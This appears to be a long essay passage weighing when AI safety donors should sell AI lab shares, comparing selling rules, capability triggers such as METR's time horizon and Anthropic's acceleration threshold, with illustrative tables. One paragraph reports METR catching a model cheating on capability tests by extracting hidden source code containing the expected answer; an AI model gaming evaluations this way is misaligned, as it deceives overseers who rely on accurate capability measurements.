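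Defenders of hedging can reply that governments have usually left listed shareholders in place. Intel's shareholders prospered, the railways' owners got their companies back, and even Fannie Mae's shareholders kept their shares. A government that wants private investors to pay for data centres also has a reason not to frighten them. This is a good reply to the fear of losing everything, but a weaker one to the fear of missing out on the gains, because the railway owners got only pre-war earnings and Fannie Mae's shareholders got almost nothing. Intel is also a poor guide, since the government was rescuing a struggling company, not taking over a successful one.

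Waiting does less good if the risk of blocked access is concentrated in the fast future. In the earlier example, AI shares were equally likely to rise tenfold (the fast future) or stay flat. Waiting did 7.75 units of good per dollar, 7.5 of them from the fast future, compared with 1 for giving today. A 25 percent chance of blocked access in both futures cuts the 7.75 units to 5.8. If the same overall risk falls entirely on the fast future, where it becomes 50 percent, waiting does 4 units.

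Waiting is still much better. Giving today is better only if the chance of blocked access in the fast future is above 90 percent. But that threshold depends on the tenfold gain and on the sale otherwise being certain to happen in time. With a threefold gain, the threshold is 67 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the cash would arrive too late for ordinary reasons, it falls to 33 percent.

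## Should a funder sell early or hold, and by what rule?

Selling lab shares and giving money away are separate decisions. A holder can sell and donate the money immediately, sell and invest in other AI companies, or keep the shares for the intelligence explosion. AI safety donors have argued for each of these.

### Sell and give now

Supporters of giving now want holders to sell and donate more than half of the lab shares they plan to give away, even if the holders expect those shares to beat the market by a wide margin. Much of their case rests on crowding out and the slowness of some safety work, but they also point to the futures in which lab shares do best.

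AI investments will probably return the most if transformative AI is only a few years away. That is also when donors would most regret not having spent more earlier, because it would be too late to train researchers or win the trust of officials. If transformative AI takes longer, lab shares will probably do less well, so donors gain less by holding them.

This reasoning leaves out the case in which shares rise well before the decisive period ends. If the price triples in 2028 and the AI arrives in 2031, a funder has time to spend the gain. The argument is strong for work that takes years and weaker for things that money can buy quickly, such as computing power.

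Some holders have acted on such advice. After reading about safety groups that were short of money, one sold $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than they had planned.

### Sell, but stay invested in AI

Other donors would sell Anthropic shares as soon as the lock-up allows and move the money into other AI investments. They argue that those investments can earn as much, mostly by using borrowed money, and that AI safety donors together hold far too much Anthropic stock. The person who made this case most fully in mid-2026 thought the argument about returns was about five times as important as the one about overexposure, though some collaborators disagreed.

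The argument about returns depends on risk. One investor guessed that Anthropic's shares are two to three times as risky as a fund of AI and chip companies. Suppose they are 2.5 times as risky and should earn 50 percent a year more than the cost of borrowing. A donor could match that return with a fund that earns 20 percent more than the cost of borrowing, by borrowing $1.50 for every $1 of their own and investing it all in the fund. But chip companies lost 43 percent of their value in the autumn of 2026, and a donor who had borrowed that much to buy chip shares would have lost everything.

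A better argument for selling early is that donors are overexposed to Anthropic. Their shares will be worth most if Anthropic pulls ahead, but safety donations may matter less in that case if it is also the most careful lab. If Meta or a Chinese lab pulls ahead, donors will want money that their Anthropic shares may no longer provide. The effect could be small, because donors might also have better access to AI labour if Anthropic leads, so their donations could achieve more.

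Another advantage of listed AI companies was that holders could sell their shares on any trading day, but Anthropic's shareholders will be able to do the same once the lock-up ends. A donor who swaps one AI company's shares for another's still has a reason to hope for a boom and play down its dangers.

Anthropic's founders can sell or give away 98 percent of the shares they had at the listing before losing their vote in the founders' controlling share, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Fear of losing control is therefore a weak reason for them to hold those shares.

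### Hold for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's case for holding depends mainly on AI labour becoming cheap and plentiful. A rough estimate from mid-2026 supports part of that case but still favours spending now. In that estimate, $1 billion spent on safety groups today would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The same $1 billion, invested and then spent on computing power during the intelligence explosion, would cut it by about 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 with much better investments. An extra dollar would therefore do 1.5 to 4 times as much good today.

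The same donor would still spend most of the money later, because safety groups can't absorb it all. Funding them until superintelligence would take about $7 billion of today's money, and donors may have more than $100 billion. The $7 billion assumes spending of $1.5 billion a year that grows 1.6-fold annually, paid for by investments that double every year:

1.5 / ln(2 / 1.6) ≈ 6.7.

If the investments grew only 1.7-fold a year, the bill would be about $25 billion. The donor rightly called these figures unstable. But even at $25 billion, donors as a group could fund every good project now and still hold most of their money.

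That limit doesn't affect small donors, who can also look for projects that large funders miss or won't pay for. In one grant round, a recommender estimated that groups outside the largest funder's reach had to meet a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. A donor who can find such a project today, and expects the gap to close, needs 1.5 to 3 times as much growth to justify waiting. If an ordinary donor would need 2.5-fold growth, this donor might need up to 7.5-fold.

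### Four selling rules

The simplest rule is to sell everything as soon as possible. It needs no forecast and protects the donor from a crash, but gives up any later gain.

Under a fixed yearly sell-down, the donor sells the same number of shares each year, such as a quarter of the original holding for four years. The rule should set a number of shares rather than a sum of money, because raising a fixed sum means selling more shares when the price is low. Raising $10 million takes 100,000 shares at $100 but 200,000 at $50. Charities would prefer the fixed sum, since they have salaries to pay.

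Under a price trigger, the donor sells when the share price reaches a set level, because a higher price leaves less to gain from holding. On the falling schedule, a dollar does 0.7 units of good in 2028, 0.4 in 2029 and 0.1 in 2030. A donor holding the share that will be worth $1,000 if transformative AI arrives should therefore sell at any price above $571 in 2028 or $250 in 2029, because even $1,000 a year later would do less good. On the rising schedule, where money does more good every year after 2028, no price is high enough to justify giving early if the donor is sure of selling in time. The price the donor originally paid matters only for tax.

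With a capability trigger, the donor sells when AI systems reach some measured ability. This ties the sale to the problem the donor wants to solve, but someone has to measure the ability and publish the result in time.

### What the capability measures show

METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate for the trigger. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50 or 80 percent. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, that length has doubled about every four months. At this pace, a donor who sets the trigger at double the right level will sell only about four months late.

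The time horizon is getting less reliable as models improve. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases, so that choice could have decided whether the test set off a donor's trigger.

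On 20 November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models still improved quickly on work that a computer can check, but they did worse when the work needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

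Naam thinks METR's time horizon badly overstates what AI does in real jobs (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Measures of AI-led research are closer to what donors worry about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success on the longer tasks kept rising at that pace, it would reach a 50 percent trigger around March 2027. But the result depends on the mix of tasks, since agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25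 percent at writing some kinds of code.

A stricter trigger has not been met. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Labs also set thresholds in their safety policies and promise to take precautions when they reach them. Anthropic's policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

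A donor who chose this threshold as a trigger could have sold on several different dates:

| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August 2026 | Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold |
| Early November | Anthropic's S-1 warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
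| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it |
| Later in November | Anthropic announced in an IPO filing that it had crossed it |

The July judgement comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports the later filing, and that METR got 1.97 when it redid the August calculation with Anthropic's private numbers. A trigger at exactly two can therefore depend on a difference too small to measure.

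Four months passed between the July models and Anthropic's announcement. If money loses value according to the falling schedule, a four-month delay reduces the good done by about 11 percent between 2027 and 2028, and 37 percent between 2029 and 2030.

The current estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts METR's central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a speed-up of only 1.4 times from the same test scores, because one model came from an unusually large training run. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

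Staff at Anthropic, meanwhile, reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this is consistent with AI progress being only about twice as fast. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. Only the methods have sped up, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to around 10 by now. A donor who planned to sell at "ten times faster" without specifying whether that meant researchers or progress could sell years too early or too late.

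### How triggers fail

Some measures stop being informative just as AI progress speeds up. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint. That figure can rise by only another 10 points, however much Claude improves. METR's time horizon has a similar problem whenever models can do nearly all the tasks in the set, so METR has to keep adding longer ones.

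A public trigger also reaches every investor at once, so the price can move the same day, before the donor sells. That helps if the news lifts the shares, but a report that AI is dangerous may lower them by making investors expect new laws. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, during the biggest fall in AI stocks for months, although other news explains much of that fall.

Prices and capabilities can move in opposite directions. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz describes returning from a holiday in November to find that the market had fallen so far that President Trump had stepped in to get Huang reinstated at Nvidia. By his account, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, in the same period. A funder with a price trigger would have done nothing that month, while one who had chosen a mathematical breakthrough as the trigger might have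 sold Anthropic shares near $74, eight days before they passed $122. Spreading the sale over a few months would reduce the risk of selling just before a rise.

The shares may also be locked when the trigger is met. Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold when staff could sell at most a tenth of their shares. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she calls naive, superintelligence arrives within a year if the speed-up compounds. With a six-month spending lag, the last useful grants would then go out around May 2027. Staff could have sold 45 percent of their shares by then, and the founders' first large release would come only that month.

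The company can also change what holders may sell. By one account, based partly on private information, Anthropic staff wanted their donor-advised funds to sell more in the April 2026 tender offer, but a cap limited those sales to $250 million.

The trading plans that Anthropic's staff must use are a further problem because they have no obvious place for a capability measure. Any capability trigger that staff use must rely on public information, or they risk being charged with insider trading.

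If all donors choose the same trigger, they will sell at the same time. One rough guess is that 7 percent of Anthropic's shares will eventually fund good AI safety work. *Anthropic Aktie* puts the total at about 13.2 billion shares after the listing, so 7 percent would be about 920 million, nearly as many as the 980 million in the offering. Another estimate, quick and unstable, is that selling 10 percent of the company over six months would lower the price by about 8 percent, which donors could accept.

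Grantmakers would have more trouble. At the 4 December price, selling 920 million shares would raise about $116 billion, more than 70 times the estimated AI safety funding for 2026. Donors could avoid some of this by agreeing to sell at different trigger levels or on different dates, with small donors going first.

### Committing in advance

Holders tend to sell less than they could when prices are rising, as staff did in the big tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic. A holder who writes a selling rule before the boom doesn't have to decide while colleagues are getting richer by holding. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* notes that trading plans work this way, because employees can't immediately change them after seeing a headline. If donors publish their rules, safety groups can also hire with some idea of when money will come.

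Anthropic also has a price trigger that may add shares to its Public Benefit Fund. According to Mint, it can apply again each time the share price rises another 50 percent. But the board doesn't have to add shares, so this is a weaker commitment than a trading plan.

The main drawback of committing in advance is that donors can't act on what they learn later. They can avoid most of this by committing only to the sale. A donor who sells on a fixed date and puts the money in short-term government bonds can still choose the recipients later, or support political work that a donor-advised fund can't pay for. A donor who uses a trigger to decide when to sell also needs a backstop date for selling whatever is left, in case the trigger is never met.

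### Four rules on three price paths

The next table gives invented prices for a holding of AI shares, as multiples of the 2027 price.

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early rise | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Late rise | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Crash | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose the donor gives away the proceeds of each sale in the same year. One unit is the good done by selling the whole holding and giving away the proceeds in 2027. Under the price trigger, the donor sells everything once the price has tripled, or in 2030 if it hasn't. The capability trigger is met in 2028, or a year late in 2029, regardless of the price. Under the combined rule, the donor sells a quarter of the shares each year, and the rest if the price triples. The averages treat the three paths as equally likely and leave out tax.

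On the falling schedule, the results are:

| Rule | Early rise | Late rise | Crash | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter each year | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Price trigger | 2.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Combined rule | 1.83 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Capability trigger, on time | 2.10 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Capability trigger, a year late | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
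| Hold until 2030 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

On the rising schedule, they are:

| Rule | Early rise | Late rise | Crash | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter each year | 5.88 | 5.11 | 1.03 | 4.00 |
| Price trigger | 3.00 | 16.00 | 1.00 | 6.67 |
| Combined rule | 2.50 | 5.11 | 1.03 | 2.88 |
| Capability trigger, on time | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
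| Capability trigger, a year late | 7.50 | 2.25 | 0.60 | 3.45 |
| Hold until 2030 | 12.00 | 16.00 | 1.00 | 9.67 |

The capability trigger does best on the falling schedule only because it fires in 2028. A donor who had decided in advance to sell in 2028 would have done equally well. Selling that year looks good partly because none of the three paths has a price below the starting price in 2028. If the crash came a year earlier and took the price to 0.4 in 2028, the average would drop from 1.33 to 1.07.

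The level of the price trigger matters a lot. If it is set at three times the starting price, it never fires in the crash, where the price peaks at 1.5 times its starting level, and the donor ends up selling at half the starting price. Lowering the trigger to 1.5 times the starting price raises the average on the falling schedule from 0.98 to 1.25, but cuts it on the rising schedule from 6.67 to 2.25 because the donor sells too early in the late rise.

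Of the rules that don't depend on someone measuring AI correctly, only the combined rule beats selling at once on average under both schedules. It is a reasonable choice for a donor who can't decide between the schedules, though it still loses 43 percent of the good in a crash if money is losing value. A donor with billions couldn't spend everything in one year, so the only practical option is to sell some each year.

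### What changes the ranking

The value schedule changes the ranking of the rules more than the price path does. Holding until 2030 is the worst rule on the falling schedule and the best on the rising one, and it gains more on the rising schedule than it loses on the falling one. If the three price paths are equally likely, a donor who gives the rising schedule only a 10 percent chance would do slightly better on average by holding until 2030 than by selling in 2028.

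That result assumes that grants made in 2030 still arrive in time. But the decisive period might end before then in both rising paths if the boom came from very fast AI progress. In that case, on the rising schedule, holding until 2030 falls from 9.67 to 0.33, from first place to last, and selling in 2029 becomes the best choice at 3.45.

A donor who gives the rising schedule a 20 percent chance should hold until 2030, rather than sell in 2028, only if they are at least 61 percent sure that 2030 will be early enough after a boom. A donor who gives it a 50 percent chance needs to be only 29 percent sure.

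The averages also treat the price path and the value schedule as unrelated. That is doubtful, because other AI safety donors own the same shares. If the falling schedule applies in both booms and the rising one only after a crash, selling at once averages 1.00, selling in 2028 averages 1.48, and holding until 2030 averages 0.80.
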